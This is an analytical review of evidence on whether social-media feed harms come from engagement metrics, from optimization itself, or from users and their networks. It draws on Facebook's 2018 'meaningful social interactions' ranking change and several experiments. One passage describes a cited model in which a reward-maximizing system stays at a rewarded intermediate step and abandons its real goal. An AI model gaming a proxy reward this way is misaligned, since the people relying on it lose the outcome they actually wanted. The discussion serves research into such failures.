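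If extreme errors are common, the same metric can backfire. Suppose a few posts get enormous scores for reasons unrelated to their value, such as a misleading headline. The stricter the selection, the more of the feed these posts take up. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb for such cases, a system whose metric has a correlation of 0.9 with value should keep at least roughly the top half of the options. To keep only the top 1% safely, as a feed does when it picks ten posts out of a thousand, the system would need a correlation of 0.99995. The outcome is even worse if the least valuable posts also have the largest errors, because strict selection then favours those posts.

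The rule of thumb is clearly too strict for some real feeds. It would forbid any selection at a correlation of 0.2, the figure one platform reported for its survey predictions. Yet Facebook's "worth your time" test reduced views of misinformation. Extreme errors may have been rare in that test, or the other parts of the score may have limited their effect. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for research on how often real metrics have the dangerous kind of error.

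Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies fit the weak version. In their model, harm does not follow if the system leaves the omitted attributes unchanged, though this is hard to arrange when nobody can list them all. Harm can also be avoided if people revise the goal as conditions change. In the example above, raising revenue and engagement quality makes sense at first because the feed has little of either. Once all four attributes reach 5, the platform should stop or choose another metric. Revision works only if the system changes things slowly enough for people to react and never destroys an omitted attribute without gaining something in return.

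People who blame the engagement metric can therefore reply that a better metric, or weaker optimization of the existing one, may be enough. The platform in the example reaches the best possible total with its incomplete metric if it stops at 10. A real platform could approximate this by adding noise to the scores or choosing at random among posts above some threshold. Limiting optimization this way is a familiar idea in research on AI risk, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several works that discuss it as a protection against badly specified goals.

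Defenders of the strong version can answer that even a small flaw in a metric may make optimizing it go badly wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a system that gets a small reward for an intermediate step and a large one for the final goal. It earns the most reward on average by staying at the intermediate step and no longer pursuing the goal. By analogy, a platform that rewards comments because they sometimes lead to friendship could end up with many comments and little friendship. But the example assumes that the system fully maximizes its average reward, whereas real feeds combine many signals, and managers keep adjusting the weights. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how close today's platforms are to the range where more optimization does harm, which has to be measured.

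### Laws that target personalized ranking

Some lawmakers have acted as if personalized ranking were the problem, whatever a platform ranks for. Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to predict things like a person's interests or behaviour. The rule has applied to the first of these platforms since August 2023, but they can keep the profiled feed as the default.

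New York's SAFE for Kids Act, which the governor signed in June 2024, goes further by prohibiting platforms from showing an "addictive feed" to anyone under 18 without a parent's consent. The definition depends mainly on whether the platform uses information about the user or her device to select or order posts. A feed that used a girl's data to predict which posts she would call worthwhile would meet this definition, as would one that predicted her clicks. The ban takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general finalizes the rules for applying it, which her office proposed in September 2025.

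Both laws restrict personalization, which is only one part of optimization. A platform could comply with either law by showing everyone the same list sorted by total likes, which would still be ranking for engagement. Lawmakers may also have chosen to restrict personalization because it is easier to define in a statute than a harmful metric is. The laws are therefore weak evidence that lawmakers hold this view and no evidence that it is right.

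### What experiments should find if the view is right

If optimization causes harm whatever the metric, removing ranking should reduce that harm. People who blame the engagement metric expect the same result. Facebook and Instagram tested this prediction in 2020 by giving some users a chronological feed.

The two views differ more in what they predict when a platform keeps ranking but changes the metric. If optimization causes the harm, harm should persist when a feed ranks by stated preference instead of engagement. This prediction is hard to test because the harm may take a different form. If hostility falls, a defender of the view can always suggest that something unmeasured got worse. A fair test would require specifying the expected harm in advance.

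If this view is correct, harm should also grow as a platform optimizes the same metric harder. But in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, the first increases in optimization are beneficial, so an experiment that compared only weak and moderate optimization might find an improvement even if the view is correct. An experiment would have to test a wide range of optimization strengths.

D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, come close to such a test. They showed 1,534 people lists of ten news items about a single event and let each person's choices affect the ranking that later participants saw. In the first condition, all participants shared one ranking, and only clicks counted. The second condition had separate rankings for left-wing, centrist and right-wing participants, and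 an item gained about 100 times as much popularity when someone said they would like or share it as when someone only clicked on it. Left- and right-leaning participants in the second condition clicked about 20% more often on extreme items from their own side than those in the first.

An earlier experiment by the same team suggests why. People with extreme views said they would like or share about half of the articles they opened, compared with 30–40% for everyone else. Rewarding likes and shares therefore gives people with extreme views more influence over what others see. In simulations based on this behaviour, clicks became steadily more extreme and polarized as the researchers increased either personalization or the reward for likes and shares. Personalization had the larger effect on polarization, which gives some support to lawmakers' decision to target it.

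The experiment falls short as a test of optimization itself because its baseline already ranked items by clicks, and the extra reward for likes and shares changed the metric as well as the strength of optimization. The human participants also saw the two changes only together, so their separate effects are known only from simulation. Each condition had only three runs per topic, too few for a significant result when the researchers compared whole runs rather than individual clicks or short blocks of clicks. The study measured what people clicked on but not whether their attitudes changed.

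## The view that users and their networks matter more than ranking

Researchers who hold the third view doubt that ranking causes most of the harm, whatever it maximizes. Someone who follows twenty angry political commentators, for example, will have an angry feed however the platform sorts it. A ranking system can only select from posts that people have written. On many platforms it selects largely from posts by accounts the user decided to follow, and it predicts the user's tastes from past clicks. If these researchers are right, a new ranking mostly changes the order in which people see what they wanted anyway, and much of the hostility in their feeds comes from divisions that exist offline.

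Facebook has made the same argument in its own defence. In a 2021 essay, *You and the Algorithm*, Nick Clegg, then the company's vice-president for global affairs, wrote that a feed consists mainly of posts from the friends, pages and groups a user has chosen, and that ranking puts those posts in order. Facebook was facing calls to regulate its ranking at the time, so the essay is better evidence of the company's position than of what causes harm.

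### Few people see most of the harmful content

*Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024), a review in *Nature*, makes the fullest academic case for this view. It argues that commentators exaggerate how much false and extremist content most people see, and how much of it algorithms deliver. Some of the exaggeration comes from quoting large numbers without comparing them to the total. For example, the press widely reported that posts by Russian trolls reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook before the 2016 US presidential election, but those posts made up 0.004% of what Americans saw in the news feed.

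Averages can mislead too, because a small minority sees most of this content. Budak and colleagues collected these figures from separate studies of American users:

| Content | Group | Group's share of all exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Links to dubious websites on Twitter, around the 2016 election | 1% of users | 80% |
| Tweets from Russian influence accounts, 2016 | 1% of users | 70% |
| Extremist YouTube channels, July–December 2020 | 6.3% of users | 79.8% |
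| Vaccine-sceptical content, 2016–2019 | under 1% of Americans | 85% |

Heavy viewers often seem to arrive with their views already formed. Those who watched extremist channels on YouTube were more likely to have expressed hostile sexism and racial resentment beforehand, and many subscribed to the channels or followed links from fringe sites. In a study of far-right videos, 41% of views came from a link outside YouTube. Only 0.4% of YouTube's recommendations led to videos from extremist channels. In another study, automated accounts given real people's viewing histories followed YouTube's recommendations and ended up with less partisan videos than those people had chosen. In Undark's *Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?* (2024), David Rothschild, a co-author of the review who works at Microsoft Research, called it "very, very rare" for people to come to YouTube for baking videos and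 end up at Nazi websites.

The concentration figures are weaker evidence against the importance of ranking than they appear. A personalized system shows more extremist content to people who click on it and less to everyone else, so it would concentrate exposure even if people's tastes differed only slightly. The 0.4% figure is more direct evidence, but it describes YouTube after 2019, when the company responded to criticism of its recommendations. Budak and colleagues accept that the problem may have been worse before then. If so, the low figure is partly evidence that changing a recommender can reduce the problem.

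Scientific American describes a rival commentary by other academics in *Nature* that calls misinformation a "bigger threat to democracy" than people think. Budak and colleagues also see a danger, and want platforms to measure exposure among the heaviest consumers, where they think violence is most likely to start. They expect people outside the US and Western Europe to see more harmful content. In 2020, only 13% of the hours that Facebook spent finding, labelling and removing false or misleading content went to countries other than the US.

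### Divisions older than feeds

Budak and colleagues argue against blaming social media for whatever grew alongside it. They point out that opposition to vaccines is as old as vaccines, and that although France's yellow-vest protesters organized on Facebook, French street protest goes back to the Revolution. They also cite surveys that followed the same people over time, in which affective polarization predicted media use and not the reverse. When Americans deactivated Facebook for an experiment, their affective polarization did not measurably change. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, people who deactivated it came to view people outside their own group less favorably.

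Social media is also only part of what people see and hear. In an interview with Grossmann (2023), *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, Andy Guess of Princeton pointed out that Americans still spend far more time watching television than using social media. He agreed that studies of television seem to find larger political effects, but added that few studies had credibly measured the effects of social media.

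Ranking can still worsen a division that began elsewhere. In the American deactivation experiment, people who left Facebook became less polarized in their views on policy issues, which suggests that Facebook had been adding to the polarization. The experiment cannot show whether ranking was responsible, because those people lost their friends' posts along with the ranking.

### Random posts instead of personal recommendations

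A chronological feed still reflects whom the user follows. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) examines how people use a feed that reflects neither their network nor their past clicks. Kalra worked with "TipTop", a pseudonym for an Indian platform that resembles TikTok and has about 200 million users. Its users rarely follow one another and mostly scroll through a "trending" feed that the platform personalizes to keep them watching.

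In February 2023 TipTop stopped personalizing the feed for 2 million randomly chosen users, with another 6 million as a comparison group. Neither group knew about the experiment. TipTop's software represents each user's tastes as a list of numbers, which it matches against the available posts. For the treated users, engineers replaced this list with random numbers close to the average user's. Their feeds therefore resembled random draws from an average user's feed, so the change removed personalization but may not have removed all ranking.

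Kalra analysed 231,814 active users of the Hindi-language version, concentrating on toxic posts, many of which attacked India's Muslim minority. In the first month, people with the personalized feed spent about seven hours on the platform and saw 19 toxic posts on average. With random posts:

- time on the platform fell by 35%;
- the number of toxic posts viewed fell by 27%;
- the number of toxic posts shared fell by 20%;
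- the chance that a user would share a toxic post after viewing it rose by 18%.

Kalra interprets the higher sharing rate as a sign that people seek out what they like. Treated users did search more, but posts found by searching made up only 0.01% of those viewed. Users mostly responded by sharing a larger proportion of the posts that still appeared, rather than by tracking down the missing ones. Someone who likes to forward one such post a week would behave this way. This fits stable tastes, but it doesn't show much effort to satisfy them.

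Personalization also had a large effect that is not visible in the averages. Among users with the personalized feed, those who had seen the most toxic content before the experiment viewed 38 toxic posts in a month, and those who had seen the least viewed 10. With random posts, the figures were about 19 and 13. Personalization therefore raised the ratio between the two groups from roughly 1.5 to nearly 4, which is a reason not to attribute concentrated exposure to user demand alone.

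The heaviest viewers of toxic posts also shared 34% fewer of them, so what the feed showed them affected what they shared. But they viewed 23% fewer posts of any kind, and in a later survey they reported spending more time on other platforms. In the talk abstract *Algorithmic Drivers of Online Behaviour*, Kalra (2026) attributes the overall fall in toxic viewing mainly to users like these spending less time on the platform. Some of that viewing may have moved to other apps.

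After the experiment, a survey of more than 8,000 users found no difference in political attitudes between the two groups. Kalra could rule out differences of 5 percentage points or more. For a statement that half of people agree with, 5 points is 0.1 SD, about twice the effect that Cunningham and colleagues' review describes as typical of ranking changes. The survey could therefore have missed an effect of typical size.

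A deeper problem is that earlier ranking may have shaped users' tastes. Kalra measured users' interest in toxic content by how much of it they had seen in December 2022, when the platform was still personalizing everyone's feed. The average user had joined that year and had probably already received months of recommendations. If those recommendations had created a taste for toxic posts, switching them off in 2023 would not necessarily have undone it, and the results could have looked the same. Kalra's model of user behaviour can't show whether this happened because it assumes that tastes are fixed.

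### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether recommendations change opinions. They built a video site that looked like YouTube, filled it with real YouTube videos and recommendations, and ran four experiments with 8,883 Americans in total.

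In the first three, participants watched an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose what to watch next from four recommendations. They could watch up to five videos, and an average session lasted 23 minutes. Some participants got slanted recommendations, with three videos on the same side as the video they had just watched and one on the other side. The rest got two videos from each side. Liu and colleagues then measured opinions on the issue from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), with enough participants to reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04.

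Slanted recommendations changed which videos people watched but rarely changed their opinions. The two exceptions came from the third experiment, on the minimum wage. Conservatives with slanted recommendations ended up 0.03 further to the right than those with balanced ones, and moderates who had started with a conservative video ended up 0.05 further to the right. In the fourth experiment, participants watched fixed sequences of videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. Which type of sequence they watched made no detectable difference to their opinions.

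The measure was sensitive enough to pick up some persuasion. Among moderates with slanted recommendations, those who started with a conservative video finished slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one. The difference between slanted and balanced recommendations was a much weaker treatment, and would change few people's minds. Slanted recommendations raised the share of liberal videos among liberals' choices by 6 percentage points, or about a quarter of a video per person over four choices. For conservatives, the equivalent shift was about half a video.

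Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out effects from months or years of viewing, or effects on a small group of susceptible people. They reply that 23 minutes is a long exposure for research of this kind. Among comparable experiments published in the same journal over a decade, the median exposure was 101 seconds, and many of those experiments did change opinions. This is a good answer to the claim that a few slanted videos radicalize the typical viewer, but not to the claim that small effects add up over years, especially since the site did not personalize recommendations from viewing histories. All participants also saw recommendations, so the experiments tested the effect of the recommendations' political slant, not the effect of having ranking at all.

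### Simulated users who follow their own side

Unlike experiments on established users, a simulation can start before anyone follows anyone. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) created 500 artificial users with profiles drawn from a survey of American voters, including their age, religion, interests and party. They used the language model GPT-4o-mini to determine what each user posted and reposted and whom they followed.

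After 10,000 steps, the users had divided along party lines. Larooij and Törnberg measured this with the E–I index, which is the share of links between groups minus the share within them. It runs from −1, when all links stay within a group, to 1, when none do. The average was −0.84, which means about 92% of links stayed within a group. A tenth of users had 75–80% of all followers. Strong partisans attracted slightly more followers, but the correlation was 0.11, so partisanship explained about 1% of the variation in follower counts.

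Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these patterns can arise without a recommendation algorithm, but their basic platform had a simple one. Five of the ten posts in each timeline came from accounts the user did not follow, and the software favoured posts with many reposts when picking them. A better test is the version of the platform that showed posts from unfollowed accounts newest first. Users there followed their own side just as heavily, but attention was much less concentrated, and the most popular account had 56 followers on average instead of 203. The link between partisanship and popularity grew stronger. In this simulation, engagement ranking caused much of the inequality in attention but was not needed for partisan sorting.

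Changing the goal of the ranking made little difference to the sorting. Larooij and Törnberg tried six changes. The most successful, which gave priority to posts that showed empathy and reasoning, moved the index only to −0.74, meaning that about 87% of links were within a group.

These results depend on whether a language model playing a Republican or a Democrat chooses whom to follow as a real partisan would. A model given a character's party may act out a stereotype. Two other language models produced the same broad patterns as GPT-4o-mini, but all three could share the same bias. The simulation also measured whom users followed, not how they felt about the other side.

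Some evidence suggests that simulated users can resemble real ones in limited ways. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), which lists Meta among its authors' affiliations, describes a simulation with 13,835 artificial users of Twitter/X. Adding verified news to their feeds increased their engagement with news, as it had in a comparable study with human participants. That agreement covers only one change and one kind of behaviour, not whom people follow. Moving news higher in the feed had a larger effect than adding more of it, so the order of posts had a considerable effect on these simulated users.

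### What should happen to attitudes

If users and their networks matter more than ranking, neither removing ranking nor changing its metric should affect attitudes much, though the posts people see may well change. People who lose posts they like should use the platform less or go elsewhere, as some did in India. The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no detectable effect on polarization, which fits this view better than the other two, under which attitudes should improve without ranking.

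The prediction that changing the ranking will have little effect should specify how little, because the same result can look small or large. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) found that six months of altered ranking reduced affective polarization by about 0.03 SD, or 1.5 points on the feeling thermometer. A sceptic could fairly call that negligible. But the gap between the parties in the US has widened by an average of 0.6 points a year over the past few decades, so the reduction is equivalent to two and a half years of that trend.

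Even if changing the ranking had no effect on established users, earlier ranking might still have shaped their tastes and networks. A stronger test would randomly assign people to a ranked or an unranked feed when they joined, and compare whom they followed and what they believed several years later. If the sceptics are right, the two groups should end up similar. Kalra's experiment cannot provide this comparison because it left out everyone who joined after it began.

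## What followed when Facebook changed its ranking objective in 2018

In January 2018 Facebook gave its news feed a new objective called "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), a weighted count of the likes, reactions, comments, shares and messages that a post produced. Facebook ranked the feed both before and after the change, so the episode is a test of the choice of metric, not of ranking itself. The test is rough because Facebook applied the change to the whole platform, and outsiders can only compare the years before with the years after.

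Most of the evidence comes from documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, passed to the US authorities in 2021. In *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues count more than 1,300 documents, including research reports, proposals and conversations between employees. In Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, a former member of Facebook's integrity staff (the teams that work on harmful content) argues that the company's internal "posting culture" makes the leaks easy to misread. A post by one data scientist does not establish what the company concluded, and Haugen was campaigning against Facebook when she released the files.

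### Well-being in public, falling engagement inside

Mark Zuckerberg presented the change as a sacrifice, saying he expected time spent on Facebook to fall. He cited research suggesting that passively watching videos and reading articles did less for people's well-being than interacting with others. Adam Mosseri, who ran the news feed, said Facebook had been slightly overvaluing time and undervaluing interactions between people.

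Staff were also discussing a 2017 decline in comments, likes and reshares, according to Hagey and Horwitz's Wall Street Journal report, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. People had been writing fewer original posts for years, and employees feared that users might eventually leave. One data scientist wrote in 2020 that the teams had "never really figured out why metrics declined", although they suspected that professional video was crowding out friends' posts.

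These motives are compatible. In an internal training video, an employee spoke of an ethical duty not to turn users into zombies, then added that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. The same connection appears in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, where the deliberate part of the user decides whether to come back.

However, Facebook kept engagement as its metric. A spokeswoman told CNN that MSI was not a "sea change", because the ranking had already used likes, comments and shares.

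### How much a comment was worth

Metz reported for CNN in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that the team had little more than a month to choose the weights. Facebook asked more than 69,000 people in five countries what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Respondents cared more about who was interacting with them than about the type of interaction. Many placed little value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as something between the person resharing and that person's friends.

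Staff also used experiments in which some posts had received a few extra likes or comments to estimate how many more posts the recipients would write. The weights therefore partly reflected what would get people to post again, which may differ from what they found meaningful.

The reported values for the first half of 2018 were:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or a reshare without added text | 5 |
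| Significant comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A "significant" comment had at least five different words or similar units of text. A share or message could also qualify by including a photo or video. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on the relationship between the two people. The multiplier was 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers, so a 30-point comment was worth 15 points from a fellow group member and 9 from a stranger.

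Suppose that ten friends like a holiday photo, while five strangers each write a long comment in an argument under a news story. The photo earns 10 points and the story earns 45, even after the discount for comments from strangers. The formula gave an insult the same number of points as a condolence of the same length.

Published accounts of the weights differ in some details. CBS News' *Liberals to "Moscow Mitch," conservatives to QAnon* gives 15 points for a comment and 30 for one with a photo, video or link. Merrill and Oremus (2021) found in their Washington Post report, *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, that until 2020 a single-character comment counted as much as 15 likes. The simplest explanation is that any comment earned 15 points and a significant one 30, though the accounts differ on what made a comment significant. They also differ on replies to event invitations. Metz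 and CBS News give 15 points for these, while Hagey and Horwitz give 5 for a reply and 30 for a significant RSVP. Facebook revised the formula several times, so the reporters may have seen different versions.

The weight of the "angry" reaction changed most:

| Date | Value of an angry reaction, in likes |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 |
| Early 2020 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 |

CBS News describes a single cut from 5 to 1.5 and leaves out the intermediate step that Merrill and Oremus report. The first row matters more for judging MSI because it shows that reactions were already worth five likes in 2017. The extra weight on anger therefore predates the new objective and cannot explain a change that began in 2018. Nieman Lab (2021) also mentions a 2017 report that found highly political publishers were especially good at making their readers angry.

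### What Facebook's own figures showed

The change worked by the company's usual measures. Tests in August 2018 found that people spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted. The decline in comments slowed, and the number of daily users mostly rose. Metz cites an internal note from November 2019 in which staff credited MSI with more likes and comments, more daily users, more revenue and more time spent looking at the news feed. The tests and the note conflict on time spent, unless people spent more time in the feed but less on Facebook overall.

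The gains did not extend to every country. In April 2018, staff found that relying on MSI was reducing daily use on Android phones in India. By the end of September, Facebook was combining MSI-based ranking with more recommended video in 11 countries. Early in 2019, the ranking team concluded that optimizing for MSI no longer increased sessions, the number of times people open the app.

When Facebook surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, many felt that the quality of their feeds had fallen, which the usage figures did not show. One memo reported that posts shared by close connections were more trustworthy and more meaningful to users, but Hagey and Horwitz write that the harm from giving reshares and comments extra weight exceeded this benefit. The memos they quote describe misinformation, toxicity and violent content as "inordinately prevalent among reshares".

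In a December 2019 memo, a researcher explained that users who commented to complain about a post did not know the formula counted the comment as meaningful engagement and that Facebook would show them similar posts. The researcher also conceded that much of what generated engagement left users "divided and depressed". This claim concerns well-being, Facebook's public reason for the change, but the reports on the memo give no measurements to support it.

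A spokeswoman told Metz that before the launch Facebook had run three tests on a subset of users, with the MSI scale at different strengths. These better-controlled tests bear directly on the optimization view, but Metz reports no results from them.

Facebook said publicly that a ranking change is not "the source of the world's divisions", which it said had been growing for decades. It also said that engaging with friends and family is better for well-being than the alternative (Fox Business, *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*). Facebook was rebutting a stronger accusation than the one its data scientists had made, which was that the change had unhealthy side effects on "important slices of public content, such as politics and news". None of the reported figures measures whether users came to dislike their political opponents more.

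### Publishers under pressure

The new ranking showed people less professional content, as Facebook intended, and many publishers lost readers. Compared with the previous six months, traffic in the first half of 2018 fell by 13% at BuzzFeed, 12% at ABC News, 46% at Breitbart and 53% at Topix, a site with local discussion forums. Facebook had warned publishers to expect losses. These losses are weak evidence of whether users were harmed, but they gave publishers a strong reason to find out what the new formula favoured.

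In the autumn of 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, emailed a senior Facebook official about a BuzzFeed post that listed things "almost all white people" are guilty of saying. The post had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while BuzzFeed's posts on self-care and animals did poorly. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

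BuzzFeed was losing traffic and had an interest in complaining, but that November a Facebook researcher checked part of its claim. The researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on the post were more negative, as did links to 13 other popular publishers and sites. This is a correlation, and an alarming story may attract both angry comments and clicks. Accounts of the researcher's memo also do not compare the pattern with earlier years.

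### Parties that said they had turned negative

In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported on conversations with political parties in Europe. One party in Poland estimated that its posts had gone from half positive and half negative to 80% negative, and attributed the shift to the new algorithm. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement, and they described themselves as trapped in negative campaigning. Facebook staff heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India.

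The Polish figure is one team's estimate of its own output, and a party that runs an ugly campaign has a motive to blame Facebook for it. A Washington Post report from Warsaw, carried by Stars and Stripes (2021), describes an independent check by Dominik Batorski, a founder of the analytics firm Sotrender. He found that negative posts from Polish parties were more likely to be among the most shared after 2018, whereas a mixture of positive and negative posts had done well before.

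Batorski's analysis supports the claim that Facebook users rewarded negative posts more after 2018, but it gives little support to the parties' claim that they responded by posting more of them. Civic Platform, the main opposition party, had turned more negative in 2015, after it lost elections and well before MSI. Law and Justice, which was in government, became more positive on its main page after 2018. However, Facebook's report did not name the party with the 80% figure, so it may have been a different party. Batorski also examined only official pages, and much of the political arguing took place elsewhere.

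Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish public pages about politics and society. That rise occurred over the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, and those clashes would probably have made Spanish politics angrier however Facebook ranked posts.

### What outsiders could see

Researchers without access to Facebook's systems have used public data to look for effects of the change. *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties* (Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah, 2022) compared posts by local party organizations in the US. In the autumn of 2018, Republican parties began to receive many more likes, comments and shares than Democratic ones. According to Miami University's *New research shows Facebook algorithm change may have helped boost visibility* (2022), users shared the Republican posts 1,684,586 times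 in the first half of 2019. That was twice the Democratic figure, even though Democratic parties posted more often.

The researchers also collected data from Twitter and found no such jump. That makes a general surge of Republican enthusiasm a less likely explanation, though Facebook and Twitter may have different Republican users. The timing does not fit the MSI explanation well, because the jump came months after the launch and close to the midterm elections. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* quotes Reuning's caution that nobody can identify the cause without seeing the algorithm.

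For *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026) asked 1,115 American users which public pages and groups they followed, then collected posts from a random tenth of those sources. They fitted a statistical model to the trend before January 2018 and used it to project what would have happened without the change to Meaningful Social Interactions (MSI). The political share of posts was 15.5% above the projection after one year and 22.1% above it after four, while the number of political posts hardly changed.

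These are relative increases. Political posts made up about 18% of the total over the decade, so a 15.5% rise would take their share to about 21%. If the number of political posts stayed constant, non-political posts would have to fall by about 16% to produce that rise.

Zaman and colleagues collected what pages published, not what Facebook showed in users' feeds. They suggest that Facebook filtered out dull non-political posts, while political ones survived because people argued about them. A more direct reading of their data is that pages posted less non-political material, perhaps because it no longer reached anyone. If so, the study is evidence that posters adapted to the new ranking. Zaman and colleagues also warn that other events after January 2018 could have contributed, and they describe their estimates as directional.

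Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook*, used Facebook's own data on links to 1,231 news sites that Americans viewed between 2017 and 2020. Engagement with news began to rise in 2018. Liberals and conservatives grew moderately further apart in the sites they clicked on, and the proportion of clicks on low-quality sites dipped suddenly, then rose.

Fraxanet and colleagues identify a second turning point in early 2020, when Facebook appears to have removed the boost for reshares while keeping the one for comments. Engagement then fell, but the gap between liberals and conservatives widened far more than in 2018, and low-quality sites gained ground again. If the weight on reshares had been the main cause of these problems, removing it should have reduced them. However, the Covid-19 pandemic began at about the same time, and the researchers say their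 analysis cannot separate the effects of the ranking from those of outside events.

Negative posts also don't always attract more engagement. Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak (2025), in *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement*, analysed about six million Facebook posts by 97 media organizations in six countries and found that negative posts drew less engagement than other posts. Their data start in January 2020, when Facebook was already cutting the weight of reactions, so they cannot show what happened in 2018. The data also cover only news organizations, whereas the complaints about attack politics came from parties.

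### Taking out one term: downstream MSI

Facebook's later changes to single parts of the formula are better evidence than the launch. The most informative changes involved *downstream MSI*. Most of a post's score came from predictions about the user who would see it, but the downstream part estimated how much other people would comment on the post and share it as it passed along a chain of reshares.

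Suppose, using invented numbers, that a user's own likely actions add 1.2 points to the score of a friend's photo and 0.9 to that of a rumour about vaccines, so the photo ranks first. Suppose also that there is a 2% chance she will reshare the rumour, and that a reshare would bring in 50 points' worth of comments and further shares from other people. The downstream part of the score then adds 0.02 × 50 = 1 point, which raises the rumour to 1.9. Facebook now ranks the rumour first because she might pass it on, even though she is no more interested in it than before.

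Early tests showed that reducing this part of the score for civic and health posts limited the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for both categories in spring 2020. The rest of the ranking stayed the same, so the drop in the spread of false content is hard to attribute to generally weaker optimization or a different pool of posts. This is much closer to a clean comparison of metrics than anything from January 2018. But the reports do not give the size of the effect, and false content is only one of the harms at issue.

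Facebook staff wanted to go further. Their internal note, *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, announced a month-long test in most of the countries the company considered at highest risk of violence, excluding the US. For one group of users, Facebook would stop using the downstream share prediction to rank any posts. Two other groups would get limits on reshares, one slowing fast-moving posts and the other demoting posts that had already been through two or more reshares. A control group would keep the existing ranking. The staff wanted to cover all posts because the software that identified civic content missed much of it in these countries. They also preferred a rule that did not require Facebook to judge individual posts.

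In April 2020, Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, presented Zuckerberg with a proposal for a broader change. According to her memo, he was open to testing it but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook was therefore judging corrections to MSI by their effect on MSI, so a correction that reduced comments and reshares would count as a loss even if users were better off without them.

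### Zero points for anger

When Facebook stopped counting angry reactions in September 2020, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence. Activity on the platform did not change. Merrill and Oremus conclude that the feared trade-off between safety and engagement did not occur in this case.

Facebook also raised "love" and "sad" to two points and stopped counting single-character comments in the same revision, so the revision did not test the angry reaction alone. The effect on politics may have been small. A year later, the head of social media for Poland's far-right Confederation party, whose angry posts generally did well, said the party had not noticed much difference.

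Changing the weights was more reliable than correcting the score afterwards. Facebook could halve the score of a post it considered harmful, which usually pushed the post far down the feed. But in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. An average post scored a few hundred points, but a few posts scored as much as a billion, and halving a score that high still left the post at the top. Such scores are the kind of extreme error that El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn about, and a cap would have limited them without changing the metric.

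### Demoting posts that are "bad for the world"

Facebook also tested a signal from outside the engagement formula by asking users whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world. It found that posts with a large audience were more likely to be rated bad. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) report in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* that Facebook's engineers then trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and demoted those posts in the feed.

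The first version reduced the visibility of objectionable posts, but people opened Facebook less often. The team then tried demoting a larger set of posts, each less strongly. This second version left more objectionable material in the feed but did not measurably reduce sessions or time spent, and Facebook approved it.

So a metric based on users' judgements improved what they saw, as critics of engagement-based ranking would predict. The fall in sessions is harder to interpret. People may have missed the posts, or the fall may have been temporary, as it was when YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos. Roose and colleagues do not report how long the tests lasted.

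After the November 2020 US election, Facebook gave more weight to its quality scores for news publishers. This made CNN, the New York Times and NPR more visible, and highly partisan pages such as Breitbart and Occupy Democrats less visible. Some employees asked to keep the "nicer news feed", but Facebook reversed the change.

In 2021 Facebook partly reversed the MSI change. In August the company said it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely someone was to comment on or share political content. Lars Backstrom, the vice-president for news feed ranking, said that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides of engagement-based metrics outweighed the benefits.

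*Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) tracks reactions to posts by 40 US news organizations. Reactions fell steadily over those years although the organizations kept posting, and the paper attributes the fall to the ranking changes. Interest in news also drops after a presidential election, which may account for some of the early decline. Zaman and colleagues found that the share of pages' posts that were political barely changed after early 2021. Facebook apparently made political news less visible without causing pages to post less of it.

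### A bad metric, or a good one that people learned to game

People who blame the choice of metric can point to flaws in MSI that were visible from the start. Users had told Facebook before the launch that they did not value reshares much, yet MSI gave 30 points to a reshare with a few words of text. When Facebook later removed the downstream prediction and the points for anger, misinformation fell, even though Facebook still optimized the feed as heavily as before. The reports do not mention anyone checking whether other harms grew instead.

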